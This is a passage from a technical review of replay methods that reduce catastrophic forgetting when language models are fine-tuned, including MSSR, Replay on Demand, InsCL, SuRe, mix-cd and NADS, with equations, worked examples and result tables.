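| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5 | 53.0 | 54.4 |

Fixed replay, at regular intervals, added only 0.7 and 0.5 points, which could be chance because each run used one random seed. There was also little forgetting to prevent, since the stream was short and its last two datasets were both math. MSSR's larger gain doesn't come only from better retention, because Qwen improved most in competition math, from 28.6 to 31.7, which no later dataset could have made the model forget.

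The amount of replay may also have been tiny. Each stage had 2,000 steps with 256 examples per step, which allows six replays at the default intervals. If each replay is a single mixed batch, as the equations suggest, the model would see about 460 old examples among the 512,000 in a stage.

Replay helped more in a stream of 11 datasets. Qwen's average final score was 67.3 without replay, 70.6 with fixed replay and 75.0 with MSSR. In this stream, five sets of competition problems followed grade-school math. The final grade-school score was 54.0 without replay, 70.6 with fixed replay and 74.8 with MSSR.

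The exact intervals seem to matter less than whether they grow. In a separate test, average accuracy was 76.1% with a constant interval of 3, 77.8% with intervals of 1, 3, 7 and 15, and 78.5% with MSSR's intervals of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15. The scores differ between Lu and colleagues' two tables on buffer size, but in both, increasing the buffer from 512 to 2,048 examples helps considerably, and doubling it to 4,096 adds less than 1.5 points.

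### Replaying what the model has started to forget

MSSR estimates forgetting from a formula. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures it during training and uses the result to set the share of replayed data. The experiments cover continued pretraining, which is further training on raw text, in this case legal documents or German. They don't test instruction tuning.

At each step, the method computes a score for every text in a pool of old and new material:

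$$\rho(x)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\text{now}}(x)-\ell_{\text{specialist}}(x) & \text{for new text}\\[2pt] \ell_{\text{now}}(x)-\ell_{\text{start}}(x) & \text{for old text}\end{cases}$$

ℓ_now is the current model's loss on text x, ℓ_start is the loss before the new training began, and ℓ_specialist is the loss of a model that has already trained on the new material alone. The score for new text estimates how much the model still has to learn, while the score for old text shows how much it has forgotten. The pool is twice the size of a training batch, and the model trains on the highest-scoring half.

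If a legal text has a loss of 2.4 and the specialist's loss on it is 2.0, it scores 0.4. An old encyclopedia article whose loss has risen from 1.6 to 1.9 scores 0.3, so the legal text comes first. Once the model has learned more law and the legal text's loss is down to 2.1, its score is only 0.1 and the encyclopedia article comes first. Old text that the model still predicts as well as before scores zero.

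Replay starts at zero, because the model hasn't yet changed, and reaches 19% to 32% of each batch late in training. MSSR does the opposite, and neither study compares the two schedules. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, the early collapse happened even with replay, and the model recovered as training continued, so late replay may be enough if only the final model matters.

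With Replay on Demand, Nemotron-12B, an NVIDIA model whose pretraining data is public, learned the legal text as well as it did with a fixed 10% share of replay. Its loss on general text rose 43% less, and its task scores fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. To separate the timing of replay from its amount, Thede and colleagues also compared the method with runs that held replay constant at the same average share. Letting old and new text compete caused substantially less forgetting, so forgetting depends on more than the total amount of replay.

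The advantage was less clear for Qwen3.5-9B. Its pretraining data isn't public, so the experiment used Nemotron's for replay instead. The table shows the results after training on German.

| Method | Loss on German text | Rise in loss on general text | Drop in task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 points |
| Fixed replay, 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 points |
| Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 points |

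With fixed replay, the model's task scores held up better, but it learned German slightly less well. Thede and colleagues suggest that loss on the replayed text is a weaker guide to forgetting when that text is unfamiliar, because the model can lower the loss by learning the text rather than by keeping its old abilities.

Replay on Demand removes the need to choose a replay share, but the developer must first train the specialist and then score twice as many texts as the model trains on. The developer can do some of this work with a smaller model. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches the method chose for a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the same batches. The larger model's task scores fell by 5.0 points, compared with 9.1 without replay and 4.4 with a fixed replay share of 32%.

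### When the old data is unavailable

Many developers start from a released model and have no access to the data behind it. One option is to have a model write its own replay data. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, do this in three steps:

1. The base model reads two examples of an old task and writes new ones in the same style.
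2. The latest tuned model replaces the answers with its own, since the base model's answers are often unreliable.
3. An algorithm groups the results by similarity and keeps typical examples from each group.

They taught Llama-2-7B five tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions with 2,000 training examples each. The table gives Rouge-L scores averaged over three task orders.

| Replay data per earlier task | Final average | Change on earlier tasks |
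|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | −42.4 |
| 20 real examples (1%) | 49.7 | −4.0 |
| 200 real examples (10%) | 50.3 | −3.0 |
| 200 generated examples | 52.2 | −0.8 |
| Multi-task training | 53.1 | Not applicable |

Replaying 20 real examples per task closed 90% of the gap between no replay and multi-task training, and replaying 200 added only 0.6 points more. Generated examples did better than either number of real ones. They still depended on real data, because the base model wrote them by imitating 1% of the old examples. But when Huang and colleagues replaced that 1% with other examples of the same tasks, the final score in one task order barely changed, from 52.6 to 52.5.

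Replaying real examples with only the answers replaced by the latest model's own also worked better than ordinary replay. This fits the evidence that models forget less when they train on text they were already likely to generate.

Replay mainly protects the skills practised in the replayed data. In another test, Huang and colleagues taught the same five tasks to Alpaca-7B and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on general requests. This win rate fell from 21.1% to 8.8% without replay. Replaying 1% of the Alpaca dataset, about 520 examples, kept it at 19.5%, and replaying generated examples kept it at 19.7%. Replay protected the MMLU score much less. It fell from 41.0 to 34.1 without replay and to about 37 with either kind. Replaying 10% of the Alpaca dataset instead of 1% didn't improve the MMLU score, which was 36.4.

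Generated replay hasn't always worked. Scialom and colleagues tried LAMOL, an earlier method that replays generated examples, on T0's eight tasks, and accuracy on the 12 other datasets fell from 48.2 to 33.6. *Self-Evolving Pseudo-Rehearsal for Catastrophic Forgetting with Task Similarity in LLMs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that examples a model writes itself often match the real tasks poorly and have unstable answers. A developer also has to know which tasks to imitate. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes reconstructing a broad, general-purpose instruction dataset from the model and mixing it with the new data.

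*Forgetting in Language Models* describes a simpler approach that needs no old examples or task descriptions. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a text and let it continue. It produced text that resembled pretraining data, including the start of a medical article and some Python code. They replayed this text while teaching the model Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware.

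### Penalizing changed predictions

There are two ways to train on replayed text. The model can learn to predict each next token, as in ordinary training, or a penalty can keep its predictions close to those of the old model. With the penalty, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_v \pi_0(v\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(v\mid x)}{\pi(v\mid x)}\right]$$

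L_new is the usual loss on the new task, x is a stretch of replayed text, and v is a possible next token. π₀ and π are the probabilities the old and current models give v. The sum is the KL divergence between their predictions, and λ controls the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the old model predicts "city" with a probability of 0.6, "town" with 0.3 and "village" with 0.1, but the next word in the text is "village". Ordinary training has a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.3, and pushes the model toward "village", even though the model hasn't forgotten anything. The penalty for changes from the old model's predictions starts at zero. If tuning on the new task swaps the probabilities of "city" and "town", the penalty rises to 0.21 and pushes them back toward their old values.

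This difference mattered in the Verilog experiment, where the researchers measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they used the model's own text or substitute text from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on the substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest the likely reason is that the model was learning yet another new kind of text.

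But ordinary training on substitute text can also help. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on one of five writing tasks at a time, with 1,000 examples each, and mixed in text from an open collection of web pages. They also tried a KL penalty, which, as they define it, applies to the new task's prompts rather than to the replayed text. Forgetting is the drop in the average score on six general benchmarks, and the last column shows the gain on the new task.

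| Web texts per new example | Penalty weight | Forgetting | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Adding one web text per new example prevented about two thirds of the forgetting, and adding seven prevented hardly any more. A light penalty was much more effective than more text and didn't reduce learning. A stronger penalty eliminated forgetting but reduced the gain on the new task by 40%.

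It isn't clear why ordinary training on substitute text helped these models and hurt the Verilog model, since the experiments used different models, web collections and new tasks. The Qwen models forgot severely without replay, so the benefit may have outweighed the harm from learning unfamiliar text. The two studies also got different results with self-generated replay. In the Qwen study, the generated text wasn't varied enough to make a difference. Starting from an empty prompt may have solved that problem, but the Verilog experiment is the only test of that method on a model with at least a billion parameters, and it measured general knowledge, not instruction following.

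### Replay in a released model

The British company Locai Labs made Jupiter-N by tuning NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super for Welsh, British culture and command-line work. Drayson (2026) reports in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* that 22% of the roughly 116,000 training examples were replay data. The replay data included 8,200 answers that the original model wrote to chat and instruction prompts from UltraChat, about 2,000 of its reasoning traces, and 15,000 chats from its original tuning data. Drayson chose the mixture after trials with a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family.

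The share of replay data depends on the unit used to measure it. Replay data makes up less than 10% of the tokens in the full datasets because the command-line sessions are very long.

Jupiter-N's accuracy on a Welsh science test rose from 54% to 72%, although the test has only 50 questions. Its command-line performance rose from 43.6% to 52.7%. Among its older abilities, grade-school math went from 93.6% to 94.0%, and instruction-following scores stayed level or improved. The model also completed slightly fewer harmful tasks in a safety test. The comparison is with the original model, so it can't separate the effect of replay from that of the low learning rate and LoRA. It does show that a large model can learn a new language without a measurable loss on these tests when about a fifth of its training examples are replay data.

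### What determines the amount needed

The published percentages measure different things, so the table converts them to the approximate share of training examples that were replay data. The figures are from the last stage for Huang and colleagues and the first new task for Scialom and colleagues.

| Study | Stated amount | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scialom and colleagues | 1% of each of 50 datasets | 33% |
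| Huang and colleagues | 1% of each of four tasks | 4% |
| Huang and colleagues | 10% of each of four tasks | 29% |
| *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* | One web text per new example | 50% |
| Thede and colleagues | Set during training | 19% to 32% late in training |
| Drayson | 22% of examples | 22% |

When deciding how much old data to replay, the number of abilities to protect is a better starting point than a percentage of the dataset. Twenty examples were enough to restore Llama-2-7B's performance on a single task, but a buffer for UltraChat or xP3 has to do this for many tasks. Doubling a dataset with more examples of the same tasks shouldn't double the replay it needs, but adding new kinds of task should increase it.

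The amount of old data needed also depends on how much forgetting the new training would cause without replay. There was little forgetting to prevent in Lu and colleagues' three-dataset stream and much more in their longer one. Gentler training settings also reduce forgetting, but they slow training. In small models, *Forgetting in Language Models* found that replay allowed a high learning rate without the forgetting it usually causes. A developer can therefore use extra compute either for replayed text or for more training steps at a lower learning rate.

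For some models, no amount of replay is enough. The same researchers pretrained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, which nearly exhausted its capacity, and then trained it on Spanish. With a weak penalty, it learned Spanish but forgot much of its English. A strong penalty preserved its English, but the model couldn't reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

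## Which old examples are worth replaying?

Replaying a random sample of old examples is a strong baseline. Some selection rules preserve more of the model's earlier performance than a random sample of the same size, usually by a few points, but others preserve less. The more successful rules keep examples from every earlier task, or from a wide range of material, and favor those on which the new training is likely to hurt performance.

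Choosing which examples to replay is separate from choosing the answers to train on. The method in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps old prompts but replaces their stored answers with the model's own answers that pass a reward check.

### Old tasks that differ from the new ones

Training on a new translation task gives a model some practice in older translation tasks but none in arithmetic. A developer might therefore choose to replay examples from the old tasks that least resemble the new ones. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *DYNOSAUR*, which mainly presents a cheap way to generate instruction data from descriptions of existing datasets.

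One study split the Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks into three random groups and tuned T5-3B on one group after another, with 100 examples per task. In the second and third stages, it also replayed 50 tasks from the stage before. To choose them, it turned every instruction into a vector, so that instructions with similar meanings had similar vectors, and added up each old task's similarity to all the new tasks. Its main rule was to replay the 50 tasks with the lowest totals.

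The table gives Rouge-L scores after the third stage. The paper doesn't label its two scores for earlier tasks, but the scores at the second stage suggest that the lower ones belong to the first group.

| Tasks replayed | Unseen tasks | Third group | Second group | First group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 60.1 | 58.2 | 49.3 |
| Least similar instructions | 44.8 | 63.5 | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Most similar instructions | 41.0 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 53.0 |
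| Most typical instructions | 44.6 | 61.3 | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| Least similar data | 42.8 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 52.7 |

Every rule for choosing tasks raised the score on the first group by 3.4 to 4.0 points, so the choice made almost no difference to how much the model remembered of that group. The choice mattered more for unseen tasks, where replaying the most similar tasks did worse than no replay. Yin and colleagues didn't test 50 tasks drawn at random, so we can't tell from their results whether any of these rules is better than choosing at random.

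### How InsCL divides the replay budget

InsCL, the method Wang and colleagues propose, also favors old tasks that differ from the new one, but it replays examples from every earlier task and uses the difference only to decide how many.

The first step is to measure how far each old task is from the new one. InsCL uses the Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another:

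$$W(A,B)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{a,b}\pi(a,b)\,d(a,b)$$

Here a and b are instructions from tasks A and B, and d is the cosine distance between their vectors. The plan π specifies what share of A's instructions to match with each instruction in B, and the minimum is over all possible plans. InsCL then divides a budget of α examples in proportion to distance. When the model trains on task i, the amount for an earlier task j is

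$$r_j=\alpha\cdot\frac{W(j,i)}{W(1,i)+\dots+W(i-1,i)}$$

Suppose the new task is summarizing news and has a single instruction, and we have 200 examples to divide between two old tasks. With only one new instruction to match, each old task's Wasserstein distance from the new task is the average distance of its instructions from the new one. Headline writing has two equally common instructions, at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, so its distance is 0.2. Coding also has two, at 0.5 and 0.7, so its distance is 0.6. Dividing the examples in proportion to distance gives headline writing 200 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 50, and coding 150.

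The second step divides each task's share among its instructions. GPT-4 tags every instruction with the intentions it expresses, and InsCL gives each instruction the score

$$\text{InsInfo}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{N}{f_t}$$

where N is the number of earlier instructions, T is the number of tags on this one, and f_t is how often tag t occurs. An instruction scores highly if it has many tags and they are rare. Suppose there are 100 earlier instructions. One coding instruction has the tags "code translation", which occurs 5 times, and "error handling", which occurs twice. Its score is ln 20 + ln 50, or 6.9. The other has only the tag "code generation", which occurs 25 times, for a score of 1.4. The first therefore gets about 125 of the 150 coding examples and the second about 25.

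The paper is inconsistent about the size of the budget. Its formula divides 200 examples among all earlier tasks, but its description of the experiments allows 200 for each earlier task. With 200 per task, the two old tasks would share 400 examples in the same proportions.

### InsCL against random replay

Wang and colleagues tested InsCL on LLaMA-7B with the same 16 task groups they used to analyze worsened outputs. The table gives relative gain, measured against single-task specialists and averaged over all stages and three training orders.

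| Replay rule | Average relative gain |
|---|---|
| No replay | 80.84% |
| Examples chosen from clusters of similar data | 83.88% |
| Least similar instruction (Dynosaur's rule) | 86.16% |
| Instructions closest to cluster centers | 91.74% |
| Random replay | 92.01% |
| Random replay with amounts set by distance | 93.25% |
| Random replay weighted toward rare tags | 93.52% |
| InsCL (both) | 93.71% |

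Random replay provided 87% of InsCL's improvement over no replay. InsCL scored 1.7 points higher than random replay on average and 3.0 points higher after the last task. It was ahead in all three task orders, so chance is a less likely explanation, although Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs of the same order. Each half of the method achieved most of the extra gain by itself.

Dynosaur's rule did much worse than random replay, but Wang and colleagues applied it more narrowly than Yin and colleagues had. From each earlier group of tasks, they replayed 200 examples of only the instruction least similar to the new ones. The 16 groups contain 765 tasks, about 48 each, so most tasks in a group were not replayed at all. The result is better evidence against narrow selection than against favoring dissimilar tasks, since InsCL also favors them.

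Narrow coverage also seems to explain the poor result for clusters of similar data. Wang and colleagues found that examples with a long instruction and a short input had almost identical vectors, so the rule picked many near-duplicates.

InsCL would be harder to use on a broad dataset such as UltraChat because it needs task labels to calculate distances and works best when many examples share a clear instruction. Wang and colleagues note that vague instructions could cause errors in both parts of the method.

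### Examples the model finds surprising

Another approach is to store examples that the model predicts badly, on the theory that they are hard to learn and easy to forget. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, score each example by its average loss per token:

$$s(z)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})$$

where z is the whole example, including the input as well as the answer, T is its length in tokens, and z_{<t} means the tokens before position t. The higher the score, the more surprising the example. Averaging matters because a simple sum favors long examples. In one comparison, it lowered final accuracy from 74.2% to 72.8%.

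SuRe gives every dataset an equal quota in the replay buffer and fills each quota with that dataset's most surprising examples. A buffer of 300 holds 100 examples per dataset after three datasets, but only 20 per dataset after fifteen.

Hazard and colleagues mainly tested SuRe on T5-Large, using LoRA, with streams of 4 and 15 datasets. Most of the tasks are classification or short-answer questions, such as judging whether a review is positive. Their random baseline is reservoir sampling, which gives every example in the stream the same chance of being in the buffer. They also combined both SuRe and random replay with weight averaging.

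| Method | Accuracy after 4 datasets | Accuracy after 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 39.3% | 4.2% |
| Random reservoir replay | 76.9% | 69.1% |
| SuRe | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Random replay with averaged weights | 77.8% | 72.5% |
| SuRe with averaged weights | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Multi-task training | 80.0% | 76.3% |

On the long stream, SuRe scored 3.0 points higher than random replay, and averaging the weights added 3.4 points without changing which examples were stored. Together they added 6.0 points, which left the model 1.2 points behind multi-task training. On the short stream, SuRe's advantage over random replay was only 0.3 points.

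Weight averaging requires two copies of the LoRA weights. Training updates the fast copy as usual, and after each update the slow copy moves slightly toward it:

$$\theta^{\text{slow}}\leftarrow\beta\,\theta^{\text{slow}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{fast}}$$

With β = 0.995, the slow copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the fast weights at each update. If a fast weight jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, the slow one would reach 0.63 after 200 updates. If the fast weight soon jumped back, the slow one would hardly move. The slow copy therefore absorbs lasting changes and smooths out brief ones. Developers use only this copy after training.

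The best β depends on the length of training. Raising it to 0.999 cut the accuracy of SuRe with averaged weights from 75.8% to 58.1%. Training on fifteen datasets of 1,000 examples each, in batches of 64, takes only about 235 updates. At β = 0.999, the starting weights would still make up 79% of the average at the end, so the averaged copy would have learned little.

### Surprise or equal quotas?

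Unlike reservoir replay, SuRe chooses surprising examples and gives each dataset an equal share of the buffer. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hazard and colleagues also tested a version that fills equal shares with randomly chosen examples. The table shows accuracy after training on 15 datasets, averaged over three runs of each of three dataset orders. In the versions with equal shares, they added each dataset's examples to the buffer only after training on that dataset.

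| Buffer size | Reservoir | Quotas, random | Quotas, surprising | Quotas, random, averaged weights | Quotas, surprising, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| 300 | 70.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 74.6% |
| 500 | 69.1% | 72.4% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| 1,500 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% |

With a buffer of 500, the surprising examples beat reservoir replay by 4.0 points. Random examples with the same quotas and timing beat it by 3.3, so choosing surprising ones added only 0.7. That gain grew to 1.5 points with the largest buffer, but with the smallest, random examples did slightly better both with and without weight averaging. A buffer of 150 holds only about 10 examples per dataset by the end, so a few mislabeled or very unusual ones could take up much of a task's quota.

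The amount of replay mattered more than the choice of examples. With a buffer of 300, reducing replay from one old example for every 2 new ones to one for every 16 lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 66.6% with random quotas and from 74.2% to 68.4% with surprising examples. Choosing surprising examples instead of using random quotas raised accuracy by 0.9 points at the higher replay rate and 1.7 at the lower one.

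Scoring only the answer, instead of the whole example, reduced accuracy after 15 datasets to 61.2%, well below random replay. Hazard and colleagues think this is probably because the buffer fills up with the labels that the model gives the lowest probability. For example, if a model usually gives "positive" a higher probability than "negative", nearly all the reviews selected will be labelled "negative", and replaying them teaches the model little about when to answer "positive". The same problem could affect instruction tuning, where the usual loss covers only the response and many tasks have one-word answers.

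Earlier comparisons found that surprise was a poor guide to what to store:

- Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, tested it in reinforcement learning. An agent that stored its most surprising experiences still forgot catastrophically, while one whose buffer matched the overall distribution of its experience didn't. Their explanation is that surprise marks what the system hasn't learned, which isn't what it needs to retain.
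- Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022), in *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, studied text classification and question answering. Storing examples at random from the whole stream worked well, especially when the buffer was small.
- *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a comparison in which choosing diverse examples beat choosing uncertain ones, a category that includes surprise.

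Equal quotas may explain why SuRe did better. Without them, a single hard or noisy dataset could supply most of the surprising examples and crowd out the other datasets. Hazard and colleagues acknowledge that the quotas require the developer to know where one task ends and the next begins.

Tests of SuRe on models other than T5 gave mixed results. On Llama 3.1 8B, SuRe scored 68.5% after 15 datasets, while ordinary replay scored 50.5%. The researchers tried only one order of the datasets, however, and call the results preliminary. Weight averaging slightly lowered both scores. In continued pretraining on five academic subjects, replaying surprising examples was no better than replaying random ones. The average perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.72 with surprising examples and 15.66 with random ones.

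### Examples that tuning has already damaged

Surprise measures how well the model predicts an example when the developer fills the buffer, not how later training affects it. In *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) instead look for collateral damage, their term for examples that the old model got right and the current one gets wrong. For tasks without a single right answer, an example counts as damaged if its loss was below a threshold under the old model and is above it under the current one. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the old model's losses.

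Checking every old example would take a lot of compute. Their method, mix-cd, avoids this by dividing the old data into bins, for instance by language or initial loss, and estimating the damage in each bin from examples it has just replayed. The model has to process those examples anyway. If n_k is the number of examples replayed so far from bin k, and u_k is the number of those that were damaged, the estimated damage rate and the chance of drawing the next example from that bin are

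$$\hat{\alpha}_k=\frac{u_k}{n_k},\qquad P(\text{draw from }k)\propto\hat{\alpha}_k\,P(k)$$

where P(k) is the bin's share of the old data. Suppose a translation model is learning Danish, and its old data is half Swedish and half Hindi. If 40% of the replayed Swedish examples were damaged and 10% of the Hindi ones, mix-cd draws 80% of the next batch from Swedish and 20% from Hindi. About 34% of that batch should be damaged examples, compared with 25% in a random one.

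Bai and colleagues gave all the methods the same compute, which is a stricter test than giving them the same number of examples. They count scoring an example as a third of the compute of training on it, so a method that scores two candidates for each one it replays can replay only 60% as many examples as random replay can.

Mix-cd had a better trade-off between old-task and new-task performance than random replay on all three small models tested: DistilBERT on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa on question answering, and the translation model mBART50 on Danish. At least twice as many of the examples it replayed were damaged as with random replay. The results are plotted as curves over many different shares of replay, so there is no single score for each model.

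Methods that used compute to score candidates did about as well as random replay or worse. Methods that chose the replay data before the new training began did worst, because they couldn't account for the new task. Bai and colleagues also found that automatically generated clusters worked about as well as labeled categories, which would make the method easier to use on datasets without task labels.

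However, mix-cd needs the old model's saved predictions and access to all the old data, not just a small buffer. The experiments cover only one new round of training. Bai and colleagues warn that performance on rare kinds of example could drop without visibly changing the average score.

Lu and colleagues' MSSR instead estimates damage with a formula for memory decay, while Thede and colleagues' Replay on Demand measures the rise in loss on each candidate text. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) describes how to forecast which examples a model will forget as developers correct its errors one at a time. For each correction, replaying three batches of eight examples chosen by forecast reduced forgetting about as much as replaying somewhere between 6 and 15 random batches, so good forecasts could cut the amount of replay by at least half.

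### Using a trial run to find vulnerable examples

A developer can also tune the model once without protection against forgetting, see what it forgets, and then start again with better replay data. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) describes two versions. In the first, the researchers complete a full trial run, measure forgetting on some old examples, and use the results to predict which others the model will forget. In the second, they replay random examples for the first 10% of training, then make the predictions and use them to choose replay examples for the rest. The second version avoids the extra run, but its predictions are less accurate.

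Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, adapted the trial run for developers who don't have the old data. They chose from 300,000 synthetic instructions and responses, generated by a Qwen2.5 model, in three steps:

1. They tuned a copy of the model on the new task with no protection. They call this copy the navigator.
2. They compared the navigator's predictions with the original model's on every synthetic example and selected 5% of the pool, or 15,000 examples.
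3. They returned to the original model and tuned it on the new task, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the selected examples.

The score for an example x is

$$u(x)=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0^{\,t}\,\|\,P_{\text{nav}}^{\,t}\big)\,e^{-\gamma H(P_0^{\,t})}$$

where |x| is its length in tokens, and P₀ and P_nav are the probabilities that the original model and the navigator give each possible token at position t. The KL divergence measures how far tuning has shifted those probabilities. H is the entropy of the original prediction, which is high when the model was unsure, so the last factor discounts shifts where there was no firm prediction to preserve. With γ = 0.7, a shift counts for 80% of its size if the original model was 90% sure of one of two tokens, and 62% if it was evenly split between them.

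The highest-scoring examples may be near-duplicates, so NADS also rewards variety. Its ideal set S of K examples maximizes

$$\sum_{i\in S}u_i+\beta\log\det\Big(I+\sum_{i\in S}z_iz_i^{\top}\Big)$$

where z_i is a vector representing example i, β sets the importance of variety, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is larger when the vectors point in different directions. For two vectors of length 1, it is β × ln 3, or 1.10β, if they are identical, and β × ln 4, or 1.39β, if they are at right angles. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that is fast enough for a large pool.

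They also adapted InsCL and mix-cd to select from the same synthetic pool. The table shows results for three models tuned on Magicoder, a programming dataset. The first number in each cell is the average score on four general tests, including MMLU and grade-school math, and the second is the score on the programming test HumanEval.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
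| Original model | 43.0 / 28.2 | 47.2 / 35.8 | 63.1 / 61.1 |
| No replay | 37.5 / 45.1 | 40.3 / 58.2 | 57.5 / 75.8 |
| Random selection | 37.8 / 41.8 | 40.5 / 54.1 | 57.7 / 72.5 |
| InsCL | 40.9 / 42.0 | 45.1 / 55.6 | 60.3 / 71.3 |
| Mix-cd | 41.4 / 42.6 | 45.4 / 55.9 | 60.8 / 71.4 |
| NADS | 42.5 / 44.4 | 46.4 / 57.9 | 62.2 / 74.5 |

NADS preserved the most general ability on all three models and came closest to unprotected tuning on programming. InsCL and mix-cd also beat random selection on general ability, by 2.7 to 4.9 points. But only NADS used the penalty, so the table alone doesn't show how much its choice of examples contributed.

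A second test on Llama 3.2 3B used the penalty with every selection rule. The average on the general tests was 38.0 with random examples, 38.0 with examples chosen only for variety, 38.8 with examples chosen by perplexity, and 42.5 with NADS. Selection accounted for nearly all of the benefit in this experiment. When Zhang and colleagues removed the variety term from NADS, the average fell to 40.2, so both parts of the rule contributed.

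However, the random baseline is surprisingly weak. Tuning without protection lowered general ability by 5.5 points, and the penalty with random examples recovered only 0.5 of them. In the Verilog experiment, a similar penalty on substitute pretraining text almost eliminated forgetting. Synthetic chats may be a poorer substitute for old data than ordinary text. If so, careful selection would matter more here than in true replay. Doubling the selected set from 5% to 10% of the pool raised the general average by only 0.1 points, and selecting 15% lowered it slightly.

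NADS also takes more compute. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the whole process took 113 GPU-hours, compared with 95 for mix-cd and 69 for InsCL. The final tuning run in those two methods took 57 GPU-hours, which is roughly what random selection would need. Training the navigator with LoRA cut the total for NADS to 97 GPU-hours and lowered its overall score by only 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues didn't give the other methods the same total compute as NADS, though a developer could use the extra compute for more replay or gentler training.

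They also tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Alpaca-GPT4, which is closer to a broad instruction dataset than Magicoder is. NADS scored 46.2 on the average of general ability and instruction following, compared with 45.2 for mix-cd, the best of the other methods. The results come from a single run, so the one-point difference could be chance.

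## Why can ranking examples by importance do worse than choosing at random?

Some kinds of task systematically get higher importance scores than others, so the top of a ranking can come almost entirely from one or two kinds, and the model gets little training on the rest. A random sample keeps the tasks in proportion. On a stream of image-and-text datasets, Maharana and colleagues found that random selection beat every other selection method they tested except their own, Adapt-∞. In text-only experiments, ranking by loss has also often done worse than random selection, but rules that spread the sample across tasks or topics can do better than random selection.

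In pooled selection, unlike in replay, the developer prunes the new data as well as the old. As the pool grows, a fixed training budget covers a smaller share of it. By the end of the image-and-text stream, the pool held about 3.9 million examples, so a training set of 25,000 was 0.6% of it.

### Three importance scores

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts an example's text:

$$\text{PPL}(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t})\right)$$

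Here z is the example and T is its length in tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the actual tokens a typical probability of one in ten. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss that SuRe uses to fill its replay buffer, so the two scores rank examples in the same order.

Entropy measures how unsure the model is, whatever the right answer:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability of each possible token v.

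EL2N, the "error L2-norm", measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2$$

where p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, and 𝔼 is an average over several training runs.

Suppose a model labels a review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.7, "neutral" 0.2 and "negative" 0.1.

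| Right answer | Perplexity | Entropy | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Negative | 10 | 0.80 | 1.16 |

Perplexity and EL2N rise when the model is wrong, so they can also favor mislabeled examples.

Researchers had good reasons to try these scores. Paul and colleagues used EL2N to remove half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, without losing accuracy. For pretraining text, the survey by Wang and colleagues cites a comparison in which pruning by perplexity worked better than more complicated methods. But Paul and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply when they removed nearly all the data. They suggested that the highest-scoring examples left out whole groups of images that appeared in the test.

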